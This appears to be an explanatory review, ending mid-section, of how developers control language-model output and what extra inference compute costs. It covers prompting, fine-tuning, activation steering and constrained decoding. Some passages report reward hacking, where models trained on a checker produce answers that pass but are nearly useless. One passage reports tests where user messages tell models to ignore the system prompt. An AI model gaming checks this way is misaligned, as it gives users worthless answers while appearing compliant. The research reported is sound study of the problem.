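# Extra inference compute and control over language model output: what it buys, what it costs, and whether compute costs are a lasting limit

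## What does controlling a language model's output mean, and how is its compute cost measured?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Chatbots, coding assistants and programs that extract fields from invoices run on such models, and nearly all of these uses put requirements on the output. For example, another program has to be able to read the invoice program's output, and a customer-service bot has to stay polite. Controllability is how reliably a model's output meets such a requirement without getting worse in other respects.

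Some ways of controlling a language model's output, such as giving instructions in the prompt, take little extra compute. Other methods use more compute on every request. They may run the model additional times for each word, generate many candidate answers and show the user one, or have the model reason at length before answering. Judging whether these methods are worth the extra compute requires measuring both control and compute, and both are easy to measure incorrectly.

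### How a model produces text

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, one run of the network (a forward pass) produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A decoding rule picks a token and appends it to the text, and the network runs again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product with one factor per token:

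P(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

*Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* (Rashid, 2026) reviews the usual decoding rules. Greedy decoding always takes the top-scoring token and tends towards repetitive text. Top-k sampling draws at random from a fixed number of the likeliest tokens. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, so the set is smaller when a few tokens hold most of the probability. These rules use only the scores the model has already produced, so if a rude reply scores highly, changing the sampling rule will do little to prevent it.

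### Hard and soft requirements

*Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts control tasks into two types. Hard control sets requirements for the text's form, such as valid JSON (a format of named fields that programs exchange), a length limit, or a word that must or must not appear. Soft control concerns qualities such as tone, topic, style and harmlessness. With either type, the text must also still read well. The paper's example is a request for advice on growing tomatoes that gets the reply "Tomatoes need sun water good grow", which is on topic but fails because it is ungrammatical.

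The same goal can be stated as a soft requirement or a hard one. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that states each goal at three levels of detail. In one example, the answer should express autonomy at the first level, do so through self-directed choice at the second, and contain the word "self-authored" at the third. A string search can check the third version, but the first can't be checked mechanically. Teams that need a number are tempted to replace a soft requirement with a hard marker of it, and the model may then supply the marker but do little else to meet the original requirement.

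### Scoring hard requirements

The usual score here is the satisfaction rate, the share of outputs that pass a check run by a program. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a widely used test of this kind with 541 prompts and 25 types of checkable instruction.

Even a mechanical check involves choices. If an email has to end with a set phrase and the model puts that phrase in bold, a plain string comparison marks it as a failure. Zhou and colleagues therefore report both a strict rate and a loose one, which counts a pass if any of eight versions of the answer passes, most of them with formatting marks or the first or last line removed. The loose rate can pass answers that should fail, because deleting a line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit. The result also depends on whether a prompt with three instructions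 counts once or three times. On the strict check, GPT-4 in November 2023 followed 84% of individual instructions but met every instruction in 77% of prompts.

IFEval no longer separates strong models from weak ones. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) reports scores above 80% for models with as few as 2 billion parameters (learned numbers, also called weights). The paper introduced a harder test, IFBench, with 58 new constraints. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1, scored below 50% on it.

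A satisfaction rate is useful only alongside a quality score for the same outputs, because an output can pass every check without answering the request. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), three strong models graded answers from 1 to 10 on how well they dealt with the underlying request. Given one request alone, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a substantive explanation that scored 9.33. When the request also required exactly five numbers in the answer, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the checker but scored 2.00. Among the frontier models in the comparison, those with higher satisfaction rates tended to have lower quality scores. In five training runs on small models, rewarding the models only for passing the check raised average satisfaction from 27% to 45% but lowered quality from 4.5 to 3.0.

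The same problem arises with structured data. A JSON schema specifies which fields a record must have and the type of each. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests systems that enforce schemas on 10,000 real schemas, and scores their speed, the range of constraints they cover and the quality of their output. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores compliance with the schema separately from the accuracy of the values, because an invoice record can match its schema and still have the wrong total.

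### Scoring soft requirements

No short program can determine whether a reply is kind, so developers can instead use an attribute classifier, a second network that estimates the probability that a text has a given attribute, such as kindness. A reward model is similar but scores how well a text meets a goal. Developers commonly train it on pairs of answers that people have compared.

Another language model can also score the output. Xu and colleagues use GPT-4.1 mini to give each answer 0 to 4 points each for expressing the target concept, following the instruction and fluency. They combine the three scores with a harmonic mean, which penalizes answers that do much worse on one criterion than on the others. For example, scores of 4, 4 and 1 have an ordinary average of 3 but a harmonic mean of 2.

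Win rate is the share of prompts for which the controlled answer is judged better than the plain model's answer. If there are no ties, a 50% win rate means the control produced no overall improvement. Win rate is weak evidence of improvement when the same reward model both steers the output and picks the winner, because the method is designed to raise that model's score.

To assess fluency, older work such as *Controllable Text Generation with Language Constraints* (2022) used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a separate language model predicts the text, so lower is better. It also reported repetition rates, which are a useful check because repetitive text is very predictable and can score well on perplexity. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded likelihood directly, their models learned to repeat phrases.

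KL divergence, the last of the common measures, needs no judge at all. It measures how far the controlled model's output distribution has moved from the original's. Write π for the controlled model and p for the original. The divergence is the average, over answers y that the controlled model produces to a prompt x, of a log ratio:

KL(π ‖ p) = average of [log π(y | x) − log p(y | x)]

Suppose the original model gives two possible next words 50% each, and control shifts them to 90% and 10%. The divergence at that point is 0.9 · ln(1.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.2), or about 0.37. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) explains that the divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so small shifts add up. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) kept totals below 10 because they saw significant signs of overfitting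 to the reward beyond that. Over a 1,000-token answer, a total of 10 allows an average of 0.01 per token, and fewer than 30 shifts as large as the one above.

KL divergence is an imperfect proxy for unwanted change because it counts every change, including improvements. A low value also doesn't show whether the output met the requirement. The measure is useful for comparing methods. If two methods reach the same reward, the one with the lower divergence has probably caused less unwanted change. Mudgal and colleagues therefore plot reward against divergence for each method at a range of control strengths.

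### The target that soft control aims at

These two quantities, reward and divergence, also define what most soft control methods are trying to do. They look for a distribution π that makes the average reward high and the divergence low:

maximise  (average of r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ p)

The solution has a closed form:

p\*(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here x is the prompt and y a complete answer. p(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, r(x, y) is its reward, and p\* is the ideal controlled distribution. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": to get real probabilities, one divides by Z(x), the sum of the right-hand side over all possible answers. β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away from the original model. A very large β leaves the model as it was, and a β near zero puts all the probability on the highest-reward answers. (Some papers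 turn the symbol over. In Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, β multiplies the reward, so a large β there means strong control.)

For example, suppose a model has only two possible replies, a curt one with probability 0.9 and reward 0, and a polite one with probability 0.1 and reward 1. With β = 1, the polite reply's weight is 0.1 · e ≈ 0.27 and the curt reply's weight stays 0.9, so the polite reply has a probability of 23%. With β = 0.25, the polite reply's weight rises to 0.1 · e⁴ ≈ 5.5 and its probability to 86%.

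Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* why the formula includes the original model. Maximising reward alone would make the model produce only its top-scoring text, even with a perfect reward. They also show that the same formula can express a hard requirement if the exponential is replaced with a factor that is 1 for permitted answers and 0 for forbidden ones. This removes the forbidden answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest.

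The formula also explains the five-number answer above. Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to express the best answer y to a request x under a constraint c as the one that maximises log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x). The first term measures how likely the answer is to meet the constraint. The second measures how plausible the answer is as a response to the request, and a checker leaves that term out.

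The target is easy to write down but hard to sample from, because Z(x) sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ sequences of 1,000 tokens. Every practical method therefore uses its compute to approximate the target. Fine-tuning does this once, before deployment, by changing the weights. Methods that work at inference (when the trained model is running) use more compute for each request. They may draw several answers and choose among them, or adjust each token as it is generated. Mudgal and colleagues derive a token-by-token version of the target that multiplies each candidate token's probability by exp(λV), where λ sets the strength and V is the expected reward if the original model finishes the answer from that point. The original model does not supply V, so a second network has to estimate it at every step.

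### Counting operations

A forward pass takes about 2N arithmetic operations per token, where N is the number of active parameters, because each one requires a multiplication and an addition. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which activate only a small part of the network for each token. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. A token therefore takes about 64 billion operations, and a 1,000-token answer takes about 64 trillion. Attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones, adds further operations, and their number grows with the length of the text.

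The number of operations alone is a poor predictor of compute cost, though, because a request goes through two stages that load the hardware very differently. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache, so that later steps don't have to recompute them. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, reading the cache at each step. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as often limited by arithmetic and decode as limited by memory.

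This is because each decode step has to move the model's weights from memory into the processor, which does very little arithmetic with them when serving a single user. Memory bandwidth has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

The remedy is batching, in which many users' requests share each reading of the weights. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the simplest version, for a model that uses all its weights on every token and for short texts:

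time per token = max(bytes of weights / memory bandwidth, 2N · b / operations per second)

where b is the number of requests in the batch. While the first term is the larger, another request adds no time. Once the second takes over, each further request slows everybody down and the cost per token stops falling.

### A worked case: one rack, 870 users

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through a realistic case, Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, with requests of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so one reading takes about 0.87 milliseconds. A thousand output tokens need a thousand readings, however many users share them. For B simultaneous users the totals come to:

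- arithmetic: 1.5 · B milliseconds
- moving data: 869 + 0.5 · B milliseconds

The 0.5 · B term is the time spent reading each user's own cache. Operators can overlap the two kinds of work by running one batch's prefill during another's decode, so the longer of the two totals determines the overall speed. The totals are equal at about 870 users, and the rack has spare arithmetic capacity only below that number.

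This settles much of what extra passes cost. Treat each additional pass as one more request in the batch, and the same formulas give the time the rack needs to serve everyone:

| Users on the rack | One pass each | Two passes each | Sixteen passes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.89 s | 0.92 s (3% more) | 1.27 s (42% more) |
| 400 | 1.07 s | 1.27 s (19% more) | 9.6 s (9 times) |
| 870 | 1.31 s | 2.61 s (2 times) | 20.9 s (16 times) |

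A second parallel pass adds almost nothing to the cost of running a nearly idle machine, but on a full machine it costs as much as serving a second customer. In the middle row, a rack running at less than half its limit can easily handle twice the load, but sixteen passes overload it.

The figure of 870 depends heavily on the assumptions. With 25,000 input tokens, which Epoch AI takes as typical of coding agents, the lines cross near 130 users. Epoch AI also estimated from benchmark runs that chips reach 65% of their stated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their stated bandwidth. Dividing the totals above by those fractions would raise the crossing to roughly 4,500 users. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check in a single pass, lowers the crossing because it uses spare arithmetic capacity.

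*Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) found that memory bandwidth still limited large batches, leaving most of the chips' arithmetic capacity unused. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason: each sequence has its own cache, so batching doesn't let sequences share cache reads. This somewhat weakens the idea of a free pass, since an extra sequence always adds cache traffic and a machine can be full because its memory is busy. How often machines run full is an empirical question, but Epoch AI's estimate that demand for tokens is outgrowing supply suggests that idle machines will become rarer.

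Sixteen answers to the same prompt can take less than sixteen times the compute of one, because they can share a single prefill. In Epoch AI's totals, prefill accounts for 1 of the 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic per user, so sixteen answers to one 8,000-token prompt need 1 + 16 · 0.5 = 9 milliseconds, six times as much as one answer.

### The overhead factor and its four bills

The overhead factor k is the compute used with a control method divided by the compute for one plain answer from the same model. Suppose a method generates n answers with a model of N active parameters, and a scorer with M active parameters processes each answer once. For short prompts, k ≈ n · (1 + M/N). Sixteen answers and a scorer a quarter of the model's size give k = 20. A single answer with a guide model of that size that runs once per token gives k = 1.25.

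A single number is convenient, but it covers four bills that need not rise together.

**Operations** follow k by definition.

**Delay** depends on whether the extra work runs in parallel or in sequence. Generating sixteen answers in parallel can take about as long as generating one if the hardware has spare capacity, while generating sixteen times as many reasoning tokens in sequence takes sixteen times as long. Ma and Patterson distinguish the time to the first token from the time to the last, and control can greatly increase the first. For example, a system that picks the best of several complete answers can't show the user anything until all of them are finished. Delay also depends on the implementation. Rashid reports 19.4 seconds per summary for existing methods that call a reward model on every candidate token, and 2.99 seconds for one that scores all candidates in a single call.

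**Memory** use grows with the total number of tokens in the cache, and the amount per token varies widely between models. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives 500 kilobytes per token for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache and uses about 35 kilobytes per token, calculated from Epoch AI's figures. A separate reward model also needs memory for its own weights.

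The cost in **money** depends on who is paying. For example, suppose a single request produces an answer of 1,000 output tokens from a model of Kimi K2.6's size, at an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens. The model generates 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI treats as the minimum speed users will accept. The example excludes the prompt, and all the extra work consists of further output tokens.

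| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 64 trillion | 128 trillion | 1,024 trillion |
| Delay, in parallel with room to spare | 29 s | 29 s | 29 s |
| Delay, one after another | 29 s | 57 s | 7.6 min |
| Cache for the output | 35 MB | 70 MB | 560 MB |
| Price of one request | $0.01 | $0.02 | $0.16 |
| Price of a million requests | $10,000 | $20,000 | $160,000 |

Sixteen cents is negligible for one careful answer, but for a service with a million requests a day, going from k = 1 to k = 16 adds $150,000 a day. A lower token price would reduce that sum but not the ratio between the two costs. These figures are for a customer, who pays per token whether or not the provider's hardware had spare capacity. The price also includes the provider's margin, which Epoch AI guesses is 50% for OpenAI's GPT models and close to zero for Kimi K2.6. For a company that runs the model on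 its own hardware, the cost depends on machine time instead. At a quiet hour with 50 users, k = 2 uses 3% more machine time than k = 1.

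## How much control do prompts, fine-tuning and other cheap methods give?

Developers have four main ways of controlling output that keep the overhead factor k at or near 1. They can put instructions in the prompt, train the model further, shift its internal activity while it runs, or block tokens that would break a required format. To justify doubling the compute of every request, a method has to control output better than these four do, not just better than no control at all.

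### Prompting

A prompt works because every next-token probability depends on all the text so far. If that text includes "Answer politely", tokens that continue a polite answer should become more likely. But a base model, which has only learned to continue text, may respond by writing more instructions. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model further on instructions paired with suitable answers. Some of this training has targeted constraints directly. Liang and colleagues describe InstructCTG, which rewrites constraints as plain-language instructions and fine-tunes a model on them. Prompting needs little extra compute at inference partly because developers have already trained the model to follow instructions.

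Adding instructions to a prompt increases the compute per request because the model has to process more input tokens. In Epoch AI's case of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, 200 tokens of instructions add about 2% to the tokens processed, so k is roughly 1.02. For a request with 50 input tokens and 100 output tokens, the same instructions raise k to about 2.3. The delay grows much less than k does, because the model processes the whole prompt in parallel.

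Prompt caching removes most of this overhead. When many requests open with the same instructions, the provider can keep the key-value cache for that opening and skip its prefill. The match must be exact from the first token, so developers put the fixed instructions first and the user's text after them. The remaining overhead is the memory for the cache (about 7 megabytes for 200 tokens on Kimi K2.6) and the time to read it at each step.

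Prompting has two weaknesses. A developer can ask for "polite" or "very polite" output but can't set politeness to 60%, and later text can work against the prompt. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 3 models a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that ruled out certain behaviours, then added user messages telling the models to ignore it. On a scale from 0 to 2, the prompt scored 0.427 for suppressing those behaviours in the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.275 in the 27-billion-parameter model. The prompt seems to have worked less well on the larger model because that model was better at following instructions, including the instruction to ignore the system prompt.

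### The 2024 comparison that put prompting ahead

Most earlier research on controlled generation used base models such as GPT-2 and added a second signal that changed the next-token probabilities. In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) asked whether those methods still helped once models could follow instructions. They assembled ConGenBench from 17 task datasets and 18 constraint datasets, and ran nine approaches on part of it. FUDGE, NeuroLogic, DExperts and Air-Decoding were dedicated control methods. The other five were two kinds of prompt, plain greedy decoding, a reranker that picked among several candidates, and a human baseline that the first author wrote.

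The prompts were deliberately simple. One kind asked the model to continue the text and make the output positive, and the other added two worked examples. The main model was Mistral 7B Instruct. For each stylistic task, crowd workers scored up to 50 outputs per method on a scale of 1 to 10, with three people scoring each output.

On avoiding toxic text, the simple prompt scored 7.86, the best dedicated method 7.48 and the human 7.92. The gap between the prompt and the dedicated method was wider for positive sentiment (8.11 against 7.53) and for keeping to world news (7.89 against 7.21). It almost vanished for sensationalist writing (7.20 against 7.18), where the prompt with worked examples did slightly worse than FUDGE. These differences aren't large next to a typical standard deviation of about 0.4, and one author is a weak human baseline. Still, the best prompt scored higher than the dedicated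 methods on every stylistic task where Ashok and Póczos scored both, and it needed no extra model or classifier. They reported no scores for FUDGE and NeuroLogic on a task of writing ironic stories because both methods ran too slowly.

Prompting did worse on structure. It produced exactly two sentences when required 92% of the time, compared with 100% for NeuroLogic, and exactly three sentences 88% of the time, compared with 96%. NeuroLogic probably did better because it drafts a likely continuation for each candidate token and checks it against the requirement. But it met a limit of one to five words only 5% of the time, compared with 72% for prompting. Both were poor at producing exactly five words (12% for prompting and 3% for NeuroLogic), and neither ever produced exactly one noun or exactly two verbs. Today's models are far stronger than a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, but the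 low IFBench scores of 2025 show that checkable constraints remained a weak point for prompting.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning controls output through the model's weights rather than the prompt. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect answers that meet the requirement and adjust the weights to make those answers more likely. Each request then takes the same compute as before, or less if the training replaces a long prompt.

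Full fine-tuning changes every weight and produces a complete new copy of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is lighter. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns a small correction from two narrow matrices, A and B:

output = xW + α · xAB

Here x is the input to that part of the network and α sets the strength of the correction. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 4, A and B together have 32,768, or 0.2% as many. After training, a developer can permanently add α · AB to W, and each request then takes exactly as much compute as with the original model. Wu, Yu and colleagues note that this isn't practical for a provider that serves many adapters from one copy of the model. The provider then has to keep the adapters separate and swap them during decoding, which adds some compute.

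Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The best-known version, direct preference optimization (DPO), follows from the ideal distribution for soft control, in which an answer's probability is proportional to p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Solving that formula for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β · log [π(y | x) / p(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The troublesome term is Z(x), the sum over every possible answer. But both answers in a pair share the same prompt, so when one subtracts their rewards, Z(x) cancels. Writing y₊ for the preferred answer and y₋ for the rejected one, training can therefore minimise:

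−log σ( β · log [π(y₊ | x) / p(y₊ | x)] − β · log [π(y₋ | x) / p(y₋ | x)] )

The function σ converts the difference into the probability that the first answer wins. The method needs no separate reward model, and the original model p stays in the formula as an anchor.

Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, point out that fine-tuning for each new attribute, or combination of attributes, needs its own data and another expensive round of training before deployment, and that it can make the model's text less fluent or less varied. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, add that fine-tuning for a new task can accidentally undo safety training. Fine-tuning also makes compliant answers more likely without guaranteeing them, which may not be enough if one malformed record in a thousand would crash another program. Training once costs less than paying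 for extra compute on every request only if there are enough requests.

### Activation steering

As a model processes a token, each layer passes on a long list of numbers, known as its activations. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to that list:

h ← h + α · w

Here h is the list of activations at some layer, w is the steering vector and α is the strength. The simplest choice of w is the difference in means, which the developer computes by running the model on texts that show the desired quality and on texts that don't, then subtracting the second group's average activations from the first group's. Steering adds almost no compute. For a model with 9 billion parameters, the addition takes a few thousand operations per token, while the rest of the forward pass takes about 18 billion. The developer can also adjust the strength of the effect directly by changing α, which prompting doesn't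 allow. But steering requires access to the model's internals, which customers using a provider's interface don't normally have.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was the first large benchmark to compare steering against prompting and fine-tuning. It tested instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, using 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. The models had to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the answer to an ordinary request. For each concept, there were 144 synthetic training examples, half of which contained it. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a steering prompt from the concept's description.

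A language model judge then scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on expressing the concept, addressing the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any criterion gives zero overall. Steering methods were helped by tuning their strength for each concept. 14 strengths were tried on five requests, and the best one was used on the five test requests.

Prompting averaged 0.894 across the four settings. Fine-tuning came next, with 0.741 for LoReFT (which trains a small low-rank edit to the activations) and 0.615 for LoRA. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, learns its vector by training and averaged 0.543. Difference in means averaged 0.239, and steering with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into many separate features, averaged 0.165. For every steering method, stronger steering produced answers that addressed the request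 less well.

The autoencoder result was partly due to bad labels. An automatic pipeline had named the features, often after surface words, so the vector for a concept might not have represented it well. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) reports nearly triple the original score after choosing features by how strongly they affect the output. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled features using the tags on Stack Exchange posts and came close to LoRA's result on several topics, but prompting still did better. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful in research than in production.

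### Does the ranking still hold?

Prompting no longer beats every steering method on AxBench's own score. Three papers tried different ways to close the gap. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained steering vectors on preference pairs, so that adding the vector makes the answer with the concept more likely and removing the same direction makes the plain answer more likely. This narrowed the gap, but prompting still scored higher on Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, at 1.547 to the vector's 1.269.

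Heyman and Vandeputte started from what a successful prompt does inside the model. They found that it shifts the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally everywhere. Their method lets the activations set the strength at each token:

h ← h + α · max(0, h · u + b) · w

Here w is the learned steering direction, and u and b are learned numbers that determine the steering strength. The version that works best on AxBench steers at every layer and is trained to make the steered activations as close as possible to those under a successful prompt.

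*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) replaces the single push with several small steps, whose direction a learned network computes from the concept and the current activations. The scores below are for layer 20, with the original AxBench results first:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
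| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Preference-trained vector (2025) | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompt-mimicking steering (2026) | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Multi-step steering (2026) | 1.015 | 1.113 |

The two newest methods beat prompting on both models, though only slightly on the larger one. The score covers just three qualities of the answer, so a steered model might still have become worse at arithmetic or easier to prompt into giving harmful answers.

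*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by running 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and measuring eleven side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusals. Every steering method that made the models express the concept more strongly than prompting did also caused more side effects overall. For example, prompt-mimicking steering on the 9B model raised concept expression by 1.30 points out of 2 but worsened the eleven measures by an average of 12% of their range.

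Their results for the 2B model, on 50 concepts, show the trade-off. Changes are measured relative to the unsteered model, on a 0-to-2 scale. The last column is the share of the overall gain that remained when the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
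| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Prompt-mimicking steering | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Multi-step steering | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 43% |

So steering can now have a stronger effect than a prompt, but prompting still gives the better balance between effect and side effects. That conclusion weights the eleven side effects equally, and a developer who cares about only one of them could reach a different conclusion. All of these models are small by current standards. Larger models tend to follow prompts better, so steering probably wouldn't have a bigger advantage there, but these tests can't confirm that.

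Steering looks more useful as an addition to a prompt than as a replacement. Heyman and Vandeputte tested format instructions from IFEval. On Gemma 2 9B, accuracy was 86% with the instruction in the prompt and 72% with the best steering method without it. Using both raised accuracy to 93%, with almost no loss of coherence. On Mistral 7B, using both raised accuracy from 62% to 86% but lowered coherence from 82 to 76 out of 100. Steering is limited here partly because one vector can't express an instruction with a variable in it, such as the number of sections.

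The preference-trained vectors of Wu, Yu and colleagues hold up better than prompts when users try to override the developer. In a test of such attacks, the vectors scored 0.870 and 0.734, while prompts scored 0.427 and 0.275. Without an attack, prompts suppressed a concept better than the vectors did.

### Constrained decoding

None of the methods so far can promise valid output. Constrained decoding can, for requirements that a program can check as the text grows. It compiles the format into an automaton, a small machine with a fixed set of states and a list of permitted next characters for each. Suppose an invoice record needs a field `paid`, which is true or false, and a field `total`, which is a whole number. With a fixed order and no spaces, a simplified automaton looks like this:

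| State | Text so far | What may come next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (nothing) | `{"paid":` |
| 1 | `{"paid":` | `true` or `false` |
| 2 | `{"paid":true` | `,"total":` |
| 3 | `{"paid":true,"total":` | a digit |
| 4 | `{"paid":true,"total":42` | another digit, or `}` |
| 5 | `{"paid":true,"total":42}` | end of output |

Suppose that in state 1, where "yes" is forbidden, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "true" 0.3 and "false" 0.1. The decoder applies a mask that sets the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity. The probability of "yes" becomes zero, and the softmax rescales "true" to 0.75 and "false" to 0.25. Because a token can span several characters, the decoder must follow each token through the automaton character by character. In state 3, it would allow the token `42}` but not `42,`.

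States 0, 2 and 5 allow only one continuation, so a decoder can write it without sampling from the model. It can add `,"total":` in one step and feed all of it to the model along with the last sampled token. This is called skipping ahead or fast-forwarding, and it can make constrained output faster than free text.

The mask can take up memory or time. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (Asadulaev, 2026) uses Qwen3.5 models, which have a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens. A table of the next state for every state and token takes 77 megabytes for a schema with 104 states and 1.5 gigabytes for one with 1,970. The alternative is to recompute the mask at every step, which libraries such as XGrammar, Outlines and llguidance have usually done on the CPU, so on a laptop the GPU has to wait. Asadulaev's engine recomputes it on the GPU in 7 to 18 microseconds, while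 a model run takes 7 to 15 milliseconds.

He compared the approaches on six JSON extractions, on an Apple laptop with the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5:

| Decoder | Model runs per token | Time per run | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| llguidance, mask only | 1.00 | 9.7 ms | 3.34 s |
| llguidance, skipping ahead | 0.72 | 9.8 ms | 2.41 s |
| Asadulaev's engine | 0.69 | 8.3 ms | 1.89 s |

Free text took 1.01 runs per token, so skipping ahead saved nearly a third of the runs. Moving the mask to the graphics chip took about 15% off each run.

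The test covered only six short outputs on one laptop, and a laptop with a single user is the most favourable case for skipping ahead. The laptop spends most of its time reading the model's weights, so processing eight tokens in one pass takes only 1.6 times as long as processing one. The model still has to process the forced tokens, because later tokens depend on them. On a server already limited by arithmetic, skipping ahead therefore shortens the wait but does little to reduce the computation. A customer who pays by the output token may well pay the same for forced tokens as for any others.

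The guarantee also has practical limits. A finite automaton can't track brackets nested to arbitrary depth, so schemas that refer to themselves need an added stack to record which brackets are open. An output that hits its token limit halfway through a value is also invalid. Asadulaev's engine avoids this by permitting a token only if the output can still be completed within the limit. Under tight limits, all 90 test outputs were valid with this rule and only 3 without it.

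### Do masks spoil the answer?

One objection to masking is that it changes the relative probabilities of the valid answers as well as removing the invalid ones. Suppose a status field permits only `complete` or `failed`. Without the mask, the model would write `cancelled` 90% of the time, `failed` 9% and `complete` 1%. If it writes one letter at a time, it starts with "c" 91% of the time, and the mask permits this because `complete` also starts with "c". After that, the mask permits only `complete`, so the model outputs it 91% of the time, although it was the least likely of the three without the mask.

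The ideal distribution for a hard requirement would keep the relative probabilities of the permitted answers, giving `failed` 90% and `complete` 10%. To get there, the decoder has to weight each token by what may follow it:

new probability ∝ p(token | text so far) × P(the finished output is valid | text so far, token)

For "c" this is 0.91 × (0.01 / 0.91) = 0.01, and for "f" it is 0.09 × 1 = 0.09, which are the right proportions. An ordinary mask replaces the second factor with 1 whenever any valid ending exists, however improbable. Grammar-aligned decoding methods try to estimate the factor properly, which takes extra work. Some sampling methods correct the distortion by drawing several outputs.

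Describing the schema in the prompt as well as enforcing it takes less compute and helps because the distortion shrinks as the model's own output gets closer to the format. Adding `cancelled` to the permitted values would fix this example. The damage from masks was small on Asadulaev's extractions. With llguidance, 49 of 52 values matched the model's unconstrained answer on the 2-billion-parameter model, and 47 of 55 did on the 4-billion-parameter model. All 45 facts that he checked against the source texts were correct on both models.

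Those extractions mostly required copying facts from a text, so they are weak evidence on whether strict formats harm reasoning. A model works through a problem by writing intermediate steps, and each step becomes input for the next. If the schema has only an answer field, the mask harms reasoning by blocking those steps and forcing the model to answer immediately. The developer can let the model reason in free text and apply the mask only to the final record, or put a free-text reasoning field before the answer field, since reasoning written after the answer can't change it.

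This remedy takes more compute. With 500 tokens of reasoning before a 50-token record, the model generates eleven times as many tokens as it would for the record alone, and the mask can't be used to skip any of the reasoning.

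## What does adjusting every token add, and what does it cost?

The correction for distorting masks weights each token by the chance that the finished output will be valid. Token-level guidance extends this idea to soft requirements such as tone or harmlessness. At every step, the decoder multiplies the model's own probabilities by a second signal, which estimates how well each candidate token serves the goal:

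new probability ∝ p(token | text so far) × (signal for that token)^strength

As in activation steering, a developer can adjust the strength directly. The extra compute is spent recalculating the signal for every token. If each recalculation takes s passes of a guide network with M active parameters, and the model has N, then k ≈ 1 + s · M/N.

### Gradients, classifiers and expert models

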